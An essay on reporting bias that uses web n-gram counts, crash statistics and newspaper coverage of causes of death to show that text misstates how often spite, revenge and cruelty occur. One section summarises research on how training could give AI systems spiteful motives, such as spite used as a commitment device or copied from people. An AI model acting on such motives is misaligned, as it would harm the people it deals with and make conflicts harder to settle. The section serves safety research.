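# Reporting bias: why text does not show how often spite, revenge and cruelty occur

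## Text frequency, event frequency and reporting bias

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often people describe something in text and how often it happens or is true in the world. On the web, for instance, people write about murder more often than about breathing. Gordon and Van Durme named the mismatch in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), which examines programs that gather general knowledge from large collections of text. The builders of such programs mostly assumed that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. This often works. One such program, KNEXT, extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and only 126 of the reverse. But repetition also depends on what people choose to write down. Cyc, an older project whose staff entered much of its knowledge by hand, at one point produced the conclusion that everyone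 born before 1900 was famous, because its records of earlier people covered only famous ones.

Anyone who wants to learn from text how spiteful, vengeful or cruel people are runs into the same difficulty.

### Mentions, events and reporting rates

Event frequency is how often an event happens in a stated population and period. Text frequency is how often people mention that kind of event in a stated body of text. The reporting rate connects the two: it is the average number of mentions in the body of text per event that happened. It follows that

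mentions = events × reporting rate

and, for two types of event A and B,

mentions of A ÷ mentions of B = (events of A ÷ events of B) × (reporting rate of A ÷ reporting rate of B).

In an invented town, people commit 10 acts of revenge and return 1,000 favours in one year. The local newspaper and the town's online forum together mention the acts of revenge 50 times and the favours 20 times. The reporting rate is therefore 50 ÷ 10 = 5 for revenge and 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02 for favours. A stranger relying only on these sources would find revenge two and a half times as common as favours, when it is actually one hundredth as common. The 250-fold difference in reporting rates accounts for the whole error, since 0.01 × 250 = 2.5.

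The identity is true by definition, since a reporting rate is mentions divided by events. It shows why we can't work out the number of events from the number of mentions alone. Fifty mentions could come from ten events with five mentions each, or from 5,000 events with one mention per hundred events.

Low reporting rates do not distort a comparison between two kinds of event if the rates are equal. If the townspeople had written about one in fifty acts of revenge and one in fifty favours, the ratio of mentions would have matched the ratio of events. When the rates differ, collecting more text does not correct the ratio. Ten times as much text, by the same sort of writers for the same sort of readers, contains roughly ten times as many mentions of both revenge and favours, so the ratio stays about the same.

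A reporting rate can also be far above one. A single notorious murder may produce thousands of articles, and because the rate is an average, a few such cases can dominate it. Fiction raises it further, since crime novels describe murders that never happened.

### Why reporting rates differ

Much of the explanation goes back to *Logic and Conversation*, in which the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative activity with a shared purpose. From this he derived several maxims that speakers normally follow and expect others to follow. Under the two maxims of quantity, speakers should make their contributions as informative as the exchange requires, but no more informative than that. Grice compared this to helping someone mend a car. If they need four screws, a good helper hands over four, not two or six.

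Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, since surplus information might only waste time, or the demand for relevance might already exclude it. But he also saw that surplus information can mislead, because listeners assume the speaker had a reason for including it. In an example from the same essay, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Nearly all bank clerks have stayed out of prison, so mentioning it suggests that there was some doubt in his case. People therefore leave out what listeners already expect, partly to save effort and partly because saying it would convey something false.

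Grice was describing conversation, where each party knows roughly what the other knows, but people writing on the web often don't know who will read them. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that the same principles still govern what these people write, and they tested the idea on image captions. A person posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to mention that 37 people are standing behind a field. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of captions from the web, actually describe where one thing is in relation to another. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

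In their most telling comparison, Kamath and colleagues gave people different instructions for describing the same photographs. Some instructions produced two to three times as many counts and spatial descriptions as others, and because the photographs were the same, the difference was only in what people reported. They also found that larger datasets, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not give models the missing skills, as one would expect if people habitually leave these details out and a bigger sample repeats the omission. These results come from pictures and captions and are not direct evidence about violence or malice, but they show reporting bias at work on a very large scale.

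People leave out the obvious, which helps explain why they rarely write about breathing but does less to explain why they write so much about murder. For the latter, Gordon and Van Durme point to the psychological and social interest that some subjects hold, however rare or common they are. They also note that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire in California will give the number of people killed and homes destroyed but will probably not mention the chipmunks. Conversely, hardly anyone would report a scratch on somebody's left bicep, because it does not matter, even though it may be less common than a pregnancy.

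Rarity and interest therefore do not always go together. Murder is both rare and interesting, and breathing is neither. Small acts of malice are harder to classify because they may be unusual but not important enough for anyone to write about. Reporting also depends on genre. Gordon and Van Durme observe that sports pages contain far more reports of matches than of crimes. The reporting rate for revenge likewise differs between newspapers, novels and other genres.

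### Spite, revenge, cruelty and deterrence

Spite means harming another person, or wanting to, for the sake of the harm and without material gain, often leaving oneself worse off. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, separate it from punishment by motive, because a spiteful person wants the harm itself, while a punisher uses it to change what the target does next. They illustrate the difference with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after a theft, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys did so when a partner had more food than they did, regardless of how the partner had got it, which looks like spite.

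Revenge means harming someone in return for a real or imagined wrong. McGaughey, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, define it in nearly the same way but note that researchers still disagree about the concept. They distinguish wanting revenge from taking it, since most people who want revenge never take it. Anyone reporting how common revenge is therefore has to specify whether they are counting desires or acts.

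Cruelty means knowingly inflicting suffering, with indifference to it or pleasure in it. Nell (2006), in *Cruelty's rewards*, defines it similarly and says that it often involves delight. Cruelty requires no grievance and can be profitable, as when a kidnapper tortures a hostage for a ransom. The categories overlap. A man who poisons his neighbour's dog after a quarrel over a fence, gains no money by it and enjoys the neighbour's distress has taken revenge and been cruel.

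Punishment meant only to deter does not count as spite, revenge or cruelty. Someone who fines a cheat only to stop the cheating would drop the fine if a warning were enough.

The boundary is less clear than that suggests, because deterrence may be why revenge exists. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013) that humans evolved a capacity for revenge because aggressors and onlookers learned from retaliation that exploiting the avenger would not benefit them. Even if they are right, a person can retaliate without thinking about the future, much as a hungry person eats without thinking about nutrition. The definitions above depend on what the person wants, not on why the capacity for revenge evolved.

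An experiment can sometimes separate the motives, because each predicts a different pattern of punishment. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) had 111 young men in Zurich play a series of games in which they could entrust five Swiss francs to another player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee sent back none of it, a quarter or half. The participant then received five more francs and could spend any part of them to reduce the trustee's earnings, by two francs for each franc spent. The trustee would learn of the punishment in some games but not in others. In some games, a computer had chosen how much to return, so the trustee was not to blame.

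| Motive | Punishes a mean return more than a fair one when the trustee will learn of it | ... when the trustee will never learn of it | ... when a computer chose the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spite, or dislike of unequal payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The participants punished mean trustees more than fair ones even when the trustee would not find out, and they punished mean choices more when the trustee had made them deliberately than when a computer had made them. So some participants paid for retribution that could not deter anyone. They also spent more when the trustee would find out, which suggests that sending a message mattered to them too. The experiment is good evidence that the retributive motive exists, but it is weak evidence about how widespread the motive is because it involved one group of young men and small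 sums of money.

In a questionnaire afterwards, the participants rated reasons for their choices on a five-point scale, giving retribution an average of 1.75 and deterrence 3.06. Their ratings for retribution had no detectable relation to how much they had spent on it. People who write down why they hurt someone may, like these men, give the more respectable reason.

Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, add a competitive motive, since people who pay to reduce another person's earnings can end up equal to or ahead of that person. An observer who sees only the act cannot tell which motive the punisher had. Counting spiteful events, in a street or in a body of text, therefore depends partly on judgements about what people wanted.

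### Why look for human spite in a training corpus?

A language model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It first learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The choice of text can affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) treats this choice as a way to shape a model's dispositions, and recommends adding favourable writing about AI to the usual training text.

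In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that spite in particular is worth worrying about. They work with the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that tries to prevent powerful AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale. They define spite broadly, as an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want, and they count vengefulness as a form of it. They fear that a spiteful AI system would have less reason to settle a dispute, because it would value the damage a conflict did to its opponent. Such a system might also cause suffering for its own sake.

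They describe four ways in which training could produce such a motive. Spite can work as a commitment device, because others give way to an agent that is clearly willing to accept losses to hurt them, and training then rewards the agent for its success. Training can also reward spite when only the top scorer survives, since hurting rivals is then as good as improving. A system might acquire spite from people, by imitating human behaviour or inferring human preferences. Finally, a habit of punishing that made sense in training might carry over to situations where it doesn't.

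The training corpus matters here because a model might learn spite from human behaviour. Macé and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from the demonstrations of a person who often retaliates even when it brings no benefit. A spiteful goal would fit those demonstrations well, so training might select for one. Demonstrations are narrower than a corpus of web text, but the paper's appendix suggests that studying human spite could alert developers to spiteful tendencies in training data that people provide. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* goes further, describing the personas a model can adopt as bundles of traits that occur together in the corpus and naming spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness among the traits of concern.

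This argument is about what could happen. Macé and colleagues do not measure how much spite any dataset contains, and they are not confident that anyone could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong. One remedy they list is to filter the data a system is meant to imitate. A developer who did this would first want to know how much spite the data contained, and might mistake that amount for a measure of how spiteful people are.

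How often people behave spitefully is a separate question from how often a model reads about spiteful behaviour. A developer deciding what to filter needs to know how often spite appears in the text, and can count mentions given a workable definition of spite. Someone who wants to know whether a faithful imitator of ordinary people would be spiteful needs to know how often people behave that way, which can't be worked out from mentions without a reporting rate. Macé and colleagues judge that a general wish to do great harm to others unconditionally is rare in humans, but that a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous. Finding many sadists in the corpus would not contradict either judgement.

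Likewise, proof that people are seldom spiteful would not show that spite is rare in a model's training text. A model's word probabilities do not show how often people are spiteful either. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that these probabilities follow how people express themselves, and that people may not bother to say that a banana is yellow.

Reporting bias can understate spite as well as exaggerate it, so a count of spiteful acts in text can't be treated as an upper limit on how many occur. Newspapers may cover a revenge killing for weeks, but if an office worker deletes a rival's files and tells nobody, the act never appears in text.

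## Murder, breathing and plane crashes in a trillion words of web text

Gordon and Van Durme wanted to show how much the frequency of things in text can differ from their real frequency, so they chose things whose real frequency readers roughly know and counted how often people write about each. For example, everyone breathes, nearly everyone has a spleen, and a race rarely has more winners than losers.

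Repetition does weed out some mistakes, which makes the assumption they attacked tempting. KNEXT, the program that collected claims about the Earth and the Sun, parses a sentence and generalises from it. For example, it derives the claim that a person may have hands from "The man put his hands in his pockets" (Rudinger, 2017, lecture slides). In an earlier evaluation of 480 such claims, judges gave higher ratings to those that KNEXT had found at least twice than to those it had found only once. Further repetition made hardly any difference.

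Some builders of such programs corrected the raw counts. The phrase "countries such as Washington" had 31 hits on the web and "throwable objects such as bean bags" had three, so the raw counts favored the false claim over the true one. A statistical model called Urns corrects for people writing far more about countries than about throwable objects. Urns estimates whether a claim is true, but Gordon and Van Durme also wanted to know how common things are, for instance that most people sleep daily while only some play the viola. The count for a true claim can still be very misleading about how common something is.

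### Body parts and verbs

Most of their counts come from Web 1T, a dataset that Google released in 2006. Google made it from just over a trillion words on public web pages (Franz and Brants, 2006, *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*). It contains counts of n-grams, which are sequences of words, up to five words long. It leaves out the pages themselves, so nobody can look up the sentence a phrase came from.

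Body parts show reporting bias most clearly because nearly everyone has the same ones. After "his", "her", "my" or "your", the word "head" appears 18,907,427 times and "gallbladder" 17,419 times. Surgeons remove some gallbladders, but far too few to explain a thousandfold gap, so nearly all of it comes from how readily people write about each body part. "Spleen" (47,216) and "pancreas" (24,230) are also rare.

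Verbs are messier, partly because it's unclear what counts as one event. A conversation could be one act of speaking or hundreds. The table gives the web counts next to the number of times KNEXT extracted the matching claim, such as "a person may laugh", from a separate collection of books, news, blogs and encyclopedia articles.

| Word or phrase | Count in Web 1T | Web count as a multiple of "breathed" | Times KNEXT extracted the claim |
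|---|---|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 | 16 | 372,042 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 | 5.4 | 179,395 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 3.9 | 16,890 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | 1.4 | 5,617 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 1 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 0.84 | 11,453 |
| blinked | 390,692 | 0.54 | 21,973 |
| was late | 368,922 | 0.51 | 31,168 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | 0.23 | 4,052 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 0.03 | 14 |

In web text, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed", nearly five times as often as "hugged" and seven times as often as "blinked". People murder far less often than they breathe, hug or blink, so these counts are a poor guide to behaviour.

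Writers do often mention some ordinary acts, such as speaking and laughing. "Spoke" appears four times as often as "murdered", and "laughed" over a third more often, probably because these verbs usually tell the reader something. Saying that a minister spoke at a conference or laughed at a proposal gives information about the occasion, whereas saying that the minister breathed there does not, because everyone in the room was breathing. People still write about only a minute fraction of the speaking they do, and they speak vastly more than four times as often as they murder.

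People inhale as often as they exhale, but "inhaled" appears nearly six times as often as "exhaled". Some of the difference probably comes from medical phrases such as "inhaled steroids", and from mentions of inhaled smoke and dust. Most of the counts in the table have similar problems. "Spoke" can also mean part of a wheel, and "It was late" often refers to the hour rather than to someone being late. A company can "breathe new life" into a brand, and a football team can "murder" its rivals. The murder count also includes murders in detective stories.

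Counting past-tense verbs also skews the comparison toward murder. A murder is over by the time anyone reports it, so the past tense suits it. People writing about respiration are more likely to use "breath" or "breathing", and the table includes neither.

Copied text also distorts the counts. In a sample that Franz and Brants published, "ceramics company" is followed by an exclamation mark 4,432 times and by a full stop only 92 times, probably because someone's slogan had spread over thousands of pages. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen, in *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, later produced similar counts from more than nine billion web pages, and removed duplicate text to reduce this kind of boilerplate.

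In the KNEXT column, the order of murder and breathing reverses. Gordon and Van Durme attribute such differences partly to filtering, because KNEXT discards claims about murder that mention no victim. The source texts probably contributed too, since they included old novels from Project Gutenberg, and novels often mention characters' breathing. The comparison between murder and breathing therefore depends on which texts one counts and how.

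Even with these caveats, the counts are a poor measure of behaviour. If nine in ten instances of "murdered" were fiction, figures of speech or copies, and every "breathed" referred to a real breath, breathing would lead by about 725,000 to 284,000, or 2.5 to 1. KNEXT gives breathing a similar lead. A person takes about 20,000 breaths a day and will almost certainly never murder anyone, so a ratio of 2.5 is almost as misleading as the original.

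The table doesn't show how widespread the distortion is, because Gordon and Van Durme chose the examples to make a point. They acknowledge that a full account would need real-world frequencies for everything one might want to learn from text, which they did not have. Ten words and phrases are enough to establish that severe distortions exist, but they provide little evidence about the typical verb.

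### Latecomers and winners

"Was late" occurs 15 times as often as "was on time". This fits the idea that people report departures from what they expect, but it is weaker evidence than the body-part counts, because nobody measured how often the people were late. KNEXT extracted lateness 31,168 times and punctuality 14 times. A gap that large may reflect how the program handled "on time" more than what people wrote.

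Races are a better test because most of them, political ones included, have at least as many losers as winners. Yet "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" only 10,430 times. Losers may instead say that they came fourth, or just that they took part, so Gordon and Van Durme also counted neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race". Together these appear 22,512 times, about a third as often as "won the race". Similarly, every Academy Award winner is first a nominee, but "won the academy award" (15,098) is more than three times as common as "nominated for the academy award" (4,551).

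So the distortion does not always favour bad news. With punctuality people mention the failure, and with races the success.

### How many mentions does a crash get?

Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases such as "car crash", "motorcycle accident" and "airplane crash" in web text and compared the totals with official figures for crashes in the United States in 2006. Dividing mentions by crashes gives a rough reporting rate for each type of vehicle.

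| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions in Web 1T | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

There were about 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash, but fewer than three times as many mentions of car crashes. By these figures, a plane crash got on average roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash (7,276 ÷ 0.403). Motorcycle crashes were over a thousand times as common as plane crashes but got less than half as many mentions.

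The figure of 18,000 is crude because it compares crashes in one country in one year with web pages that could be about a crash anywhere at any time. This mismatch probably inflates the rate for plane crashes more than the rate for car crashes, and so inflates the ratio between them, because people write about air disasters for decades and across continents, while most car crashes soon matter only to those involved. If, for illustration, the web in 2006 covered fifty years of plane crashes and five years of car crashes, the ratio would fall to a tenth of its size, about 1,800.

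Gordon and Van Durme's number of plane crashes is also too low. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Accidents by Mode* lists 88 accidents in 2006 among airlines, commuter carriers and air taxis, close to the 83 they used. It lists another 1,523 in general aviation, which includes private flying. A news story about a private plane crash would count as a mention, so those accidents belong in the calculation. With all 1,611 included, the rate drops to about 375 mentions per plane crash, or 930 times the rate for cars. Applying the invented correction for time as well reduces the ratio to about 93.

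Other errors make the ratio too low. The car figure includes only crashes that the police recorded, and it leaves out pickups, vans and other light trucks, which the Bureau counts separately. A fuller count would lower the number of mentions per car crash and so raise the ratio. On the other hand, writers often drop the word "car" because readers will assume that a crash on the road involved one, and the search missed those mentions, which makes the ratio too high. There is good evidence that plane crashes have a much higher reporting rate than car crashes, but it doesn't show whether the true multiple is in the hundreds or the tens of thousands.

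Newspapers provide evidence that does not rely on web counts. Van der Meer, Kroon and colleagues (2019), in *Mediatization and the disproportionate attention to negative news*, found 9,443 articles about plane crashes among the nearly 3.5 million that four Dutch national newspapers published between 1991 and 2015. Over that period the share of articles about crashes rose while the number of crashes fell, so a reader who judged air safety by the amount of coverage would have wrongly concluded that flying was becoming more dangerous.

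However, a good part of the rise may be due to flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014 with 196 Dutch citizens on board. Van der Meer and colleagues sorted the articles by theme and classed 91% of those from 2011 to 2015 as being about political conflict, with words such as "rebels" and "tribunal" that point to MH17.

### Five hypotheses

Gordon and Van Durme proposed five hypotheses about what people report:

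1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of what they say. They mention a man with one leg or a blue pencil, but not a man with two legs or a yellow pencil. Nobody adds that after paying for a book they owned it.
2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, even when it is no surprise, as with deaths in a forest fire.
3. People leave out trivial facts, even unusual ones, such as a scratched arm.
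4. The bias differs by genre. A celebrity tabloid and the *Wall Street Journal* will over-report different things.
5. People hardly ever write down some basic knowledge, because they are born with it or learn it before they can talk, or because it is part of what words mean. Nobody can walk through a wall, for instance, and whoever dies is then dead.

The hypothesis about expectation has the most independent support. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that, in large collections of text, writers mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when it comes in several. People who rely on such descriptions can be misinformed. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the inadequate colour information in what sighted people say. Language models face a similar difficulty, although *Do ever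 larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that very large ones overcame some of it.

Writers do sometimes reveal expected facts indirectly, as when someone complains that both their legs hurt. Gordon and Van Durme suggest searching for phrases like these.

The value hypothesis is needed because expectation alone makes too many wrong predictions. "Brown hair" appears 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times, but people would seldom mention brown hair if they wrote only about surprises. People describing someone they have met care about hair colour and often mention it even when it is common. Red hair is still mentioned far more than its share, since redheads are a small minority.

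What people value depends on who they are. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and biases of online attention*, studied how many people looked up plane crashes on Wikipedia soon after they happened. In the English edition, the number of deaths explained only about 22% of the variation. Their model implied that, for the same number of deaths, a North American airline's crash drew about 47 times as many views as an African airline's. In the Spanish edition, Latin American airlines' crashes drew the most views. These figures measure what people read about, not what they write about, and the multiples are rough because they rest on about 200 crashes in English and 80 in Spanish. Still, they make it hard to believe that one reporting rate could hold for all plane crashes, let alone for all murders.

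Genre might explain some of KNEXT's reversed order for murder and breathing, though KNEXT's filtering makes the comparison less clear. Genre also limits what anyone can conclude from a mixed collection, because adding more novels would change the ratio of murders to breaths in the text even if people's behavior stayed the same.

The five hypotheses are weak because together they can explain almost any count. A researcher can explain few mentions of a common event by saying that people expected it, many mentions by saying that they valued it, and silence about a rare event by saying that it was trivial. To predict the counts, a researcher would have to ask people how surprising and how important they find each event before counting the mentions. Gordon and Van Durme, who offered the hypotheses to provoke further work, did not do this. Some of their examples are hard to doubt, but their counts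 can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of importance.

### A murder and a petty slight

A man might kill his brother over an inheritance that neither will now receive, and an office worker might leave one colleague off a lunch invitation purely to hurt him. Both acts are spiteful, but the hypotheses predict very different reporting rates.

Most people do not expect a man to kill his brother, so it is news when one does. The value hypothesis predicts that people would keep reporting murders even in a city where they happened every day and surprised nobody, because people care about lives. Some genres, such as court reports and true-crime books, exist largely to describe such cases.

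The office snub is trivial to almost everyone, so the hypothesis about trivial facts predicts that people will not write about it even if it is unusual. If snubs are routine in that office, people would also be unlikely to mention something they expect. Text would rarely mention snubs in either case, so the lack of written accounts is no evidence that snubs are rare.

The colleague does care, and he may describe the lunch on a forum about difficult workplaces. Text with many forums in it will contain more petty spite than text made up of encyclopedias. His account could still be hard to find by counting words, because there are dozens of ways to say that somebody left you off a list, while "murdered" is the standard verb for what the brother did. Google dropped five-word sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times, so an unusual wording would be missing from those counts. Writers may also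 leave out the motive. Gordon and Van Durme list the fact that others act for reasons among the things people rarely state, and a reader can usually see that the snub was spiteful without the word "spite".

All five hypotheses are about what people find worth saying, and none is about what people would rather hide, although Gordon and Van Durme touch on this when they mention the stigma of losing a race. The office worker has a stronger motive for silence than a losing runner does, because she would have to admit to being spiteful.

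The car and plane figures suggest how this could distort a reader's picture of malice. Text mentioned car crashes less than three times as often as plane crashes, although about 52,000 car crashes happened for every plane crash. If text overrepresents killings relative to snubs in the same way, it will make human spite look far deadlier than it usually is and leave out most of the small acts. It will also leave out most of the occasions when nobody was spiteful. An office worker who invites everyone to lunch gives her colleagues nothing to write about, but anyone estimating what share of invitations are spiteful would have to count hers.

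## Causes of death in American newspapers

Nobody records how often people breathe or hug, so Gordon and Van Durme had to rely on readers' own knowledge of how common these are. But American authorities register practically every death and assign it one main cause, so researchers can compare what people die of with what newspapers write about.

In Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), Hannah Ritchie, Tuna Acisu and Edouard Mathieu compared causes of death in the United States in 2023 with news coverage of them that year. They took the 12 leading causes and added drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism because the news covers those three so heavily. The 15 causes killed about 2.35 million people, 76% of everyone who died in the country that year. For each cause, they counted the articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News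 that mentioned it several times.

Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths and terrorism killed 16 people. The three outlets divided their coverage in nearly the same way despite their different politics. Fox News wrote a little more about homicide and the *New York Times* a little more about terrorism.

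Like Gordon and Van Durme, Ritchie and her co-authors point to novelty, since nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day and a headline about it would never change. They also hold readers partly responsible, because people click on unusual stories and outlets then publish more of them.

### Over-representation ratios and reporting rates

The over-representation ratio is a cause's share of the articles divided by its share of the deaths, so a ratio of 1 means coverage is proportionate. In the *New York Times*, the ratio was 43 for homicide and above 18,000 for terrorism. It was about 0.1 for heart disease, which accounted for 29% of the deaths and 2.8% of the articles.

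The *Times* still wrote more about homicide than about terrorism. According to *What do we die of?* (2025), in the Catalan newspaper *Ara*, terrorism had 18% of the *Times*'s coverage, and homicide's ratio of 43 implies that it had around 40%. Terrorism has the larger ratio because it killed so few people. Another attack that killed 16 people would have halved that ratio if the coverage had stayed the same.

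The figure of 18,000 probably also comes from rounding the share of deaths before dividing. Sixteen deaths out of 2.35 million are about 0.0007%. Dividing 18% by that share gives roughly 26,000, while dividing it by 0.001% gives 18,000. With so few deaths in the calculation, only the order of magnitude is worth remembering.

Calvin Isch, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, covered a longer period in a study published in 2025. As Gardiner and Allan report in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, he collected 823,406 articles about 14 risks, which major American outlets had published between 1999 and 2020. In his own summary, *Death in the news*, Isch gives one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. These are reporting rates, or can easily be turned into them, and dividing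 one by another shows how much more coverage a death from terrorism attracted:

36 ÷ (1 ÷ 323) = 36 × 323 ≈ 11,600

A death from terrorism therefore got about 11,600 times as many articles as a death from heart disease. This is close to the 18,000 for the *New York Times*, but only by coincidence, because the two numbers measure different things. Isch's figures compare terrorism with heart disease. An over-representation ratio compares a cause with the whole list:

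over-representation ratio of a cause = its reporting rate ÷ the average reporting rate of all causes on the list

where the average is all the articles divided by all the deaths. Dividing the over-representation ratios of two causes cancels the average and leaves the ratio of their reporting rates. For the *New York Times* in 2023, that makes terrorism's reporting rate about 190,000 times that of heart disease, some 16 times Isch's figure. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of deaths. Isch's period includes 11 September 2001, when terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. For homicide, where the death counts are large and steady, the two studies are closer. Its reporting rate was about 110 times that of heart disease in Isch's data and about 450 times in the *New York Times*.

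An over-representation ratio also depends on which causes of death are included. The 15 causes leave out 24% of American deaths. If Ritchie and her co-authors had added those deaths and found no articles about them, homicide's ratio would have risen from 43 to about 57 with no change in the newspaper's coverage of homicide. The comparison between homicide and heart disease would have stayed at 450.

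Isch also found that coverage of Alzheimer's disease rose along with deaths from it, while coverage of cancer seemed unrelated to the number of cancer deaths. Across all 14 risks, changes in deaths over time explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

### What the searches counted

Death registers are reliable, but researchers still have to decide which articles count as being about a cause of death. Acisu (2025) gives the full searches in a methodology document that has the same title as the main article, and reports what happened when the team changed some of them.

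Counting only articles that mention a cause repeatedly reduced the number of articles, often by half or more. COVID-19 lost the largest proportion because many articles, such as stories about schools, mention the pandemic only in passing. Stroke, cancer, Alzheimer's, and kidney and liver disease also lost articles, mostly because obituaries name a cause of death once and don't discuss it. The rule makes sense for finding out which causes newspapers discuss, but it is less suitable for counting mentions of deaths, since an obituary that says a retired teacher died of cancer does report a cancer death. It therefore makes the neglect of disease look somewhat worse than it is, although Acisu found much the same overall picture without it.

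The search words for homicide were broad, including "assault", "shooting", "domestic violence", "execution" and "killing", so articles about a fight in which nobody died or soldiers killing civilians abroad could count. The team then divided this coverage by homicides in the United States. The searches for diseases were broad too, since an article on the price of insulin counted towards diabetes. Still, the 43 is better read as a figure for coverage of violence in general than of homicides.

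The figure for terrorism has a more serious problem of this kind. The search included the words "terrorist" and "hostage" and covered attacks worldwide, but the 16 deaths were all in the United States. In October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages, and American newspapers wrote about it for the rest of the year. The numerator includes all those articles, but the denominator leaves out the deaths they reported. The web counts for plane crashes had the same flaw.

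Using worldwide deaths roughly corrects for this. Nieman Lab (2019), in a version of an earlier comparison by Our World in Data, puts terrorism at 0.06% of the world's deaths in 2016. Dividing the *New York Times*'s 18% by that share gives an over-representation ratio of about 300. This is only a guide, because the years do not match and the 18% is based on an American list of causes of death. The ratio is still far below 18,000, and it is more relevant to how common terrorism is in the world. The ratio based on American deaths is the right one for an American who wants to know the risk at home, though much of the coverage was about terrorism elsewhere.

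Acisu also compared coverage with worldwide causes of death, adding diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. The latest worldwide figures were for 2021. COVID-19 dominated the news that year, but homicide and terrorism were still heavily over-represented. Malaria and tuberculosis got almost no coverage. As another check, the team ran the searches on more than 200 American news sources and got similar results, with rather more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism.

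How researchers classify causes of death makes more difference to which subjects seem neglected. On Ritchie's list, a long-time smoker who dies of a heart attack counts as a heart-disease death, but a researcher could equally attribute the death to tobacco. Pilar, Eyler and colleagues (2020) sorted deaths in this second way in *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*. They found that poor diet had the most media attention, with about 1.1 million mentions a year, ahead of motor vehicles and firearms. Newspapers that seem to ignore heart disease may therefore be writing a lot about one of its causes. Tobacco had the fewest mentions, about 169,000, although it caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017. Coverage still did not follow deaths, and the rank correlation between them was practically zero (-0.02).

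### Two local newspapers in the 1970s

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how well people estimate the number of deaths from 41 causes, and suspected that newspaper coverage distorted their estimates. They read the local paper in Eugene, Oregon, on 184 days, in alternate months from January 1975. It never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes, among them diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space.

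Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a fuller comparison in 1979, adding a newspaper from New Bedford, Massachusetts, on the opposite coast. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) reprint the counts in *Facts vs. Fears*, in a table that combines the two newspapers for some causes. Because Combs and Slovic read only half a year's issues, every rate is lower than it would be for a full year, but this doesn't affect the comparison between causes.

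| Cause | US deaths per year | Articles in the two papers | Articles per 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 99 | 21 | 212 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 528 | 28 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 82 | 11 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 48 | 6.5 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 551 | 4.9 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 56 | 2.3 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 71 | 0.10 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 17 | 0.08 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1 | 0.03 |

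The papers had about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases together, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Homicide's reporting rate was about 290 times that of heart disease, between Isch's figure of 110 and the *New York Times*'s 450. The three figures show that the internet did not create this skew, but they come from different papers, search methods and decades, so they are not evidence of a trend.

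### Do readers absorb the skew?

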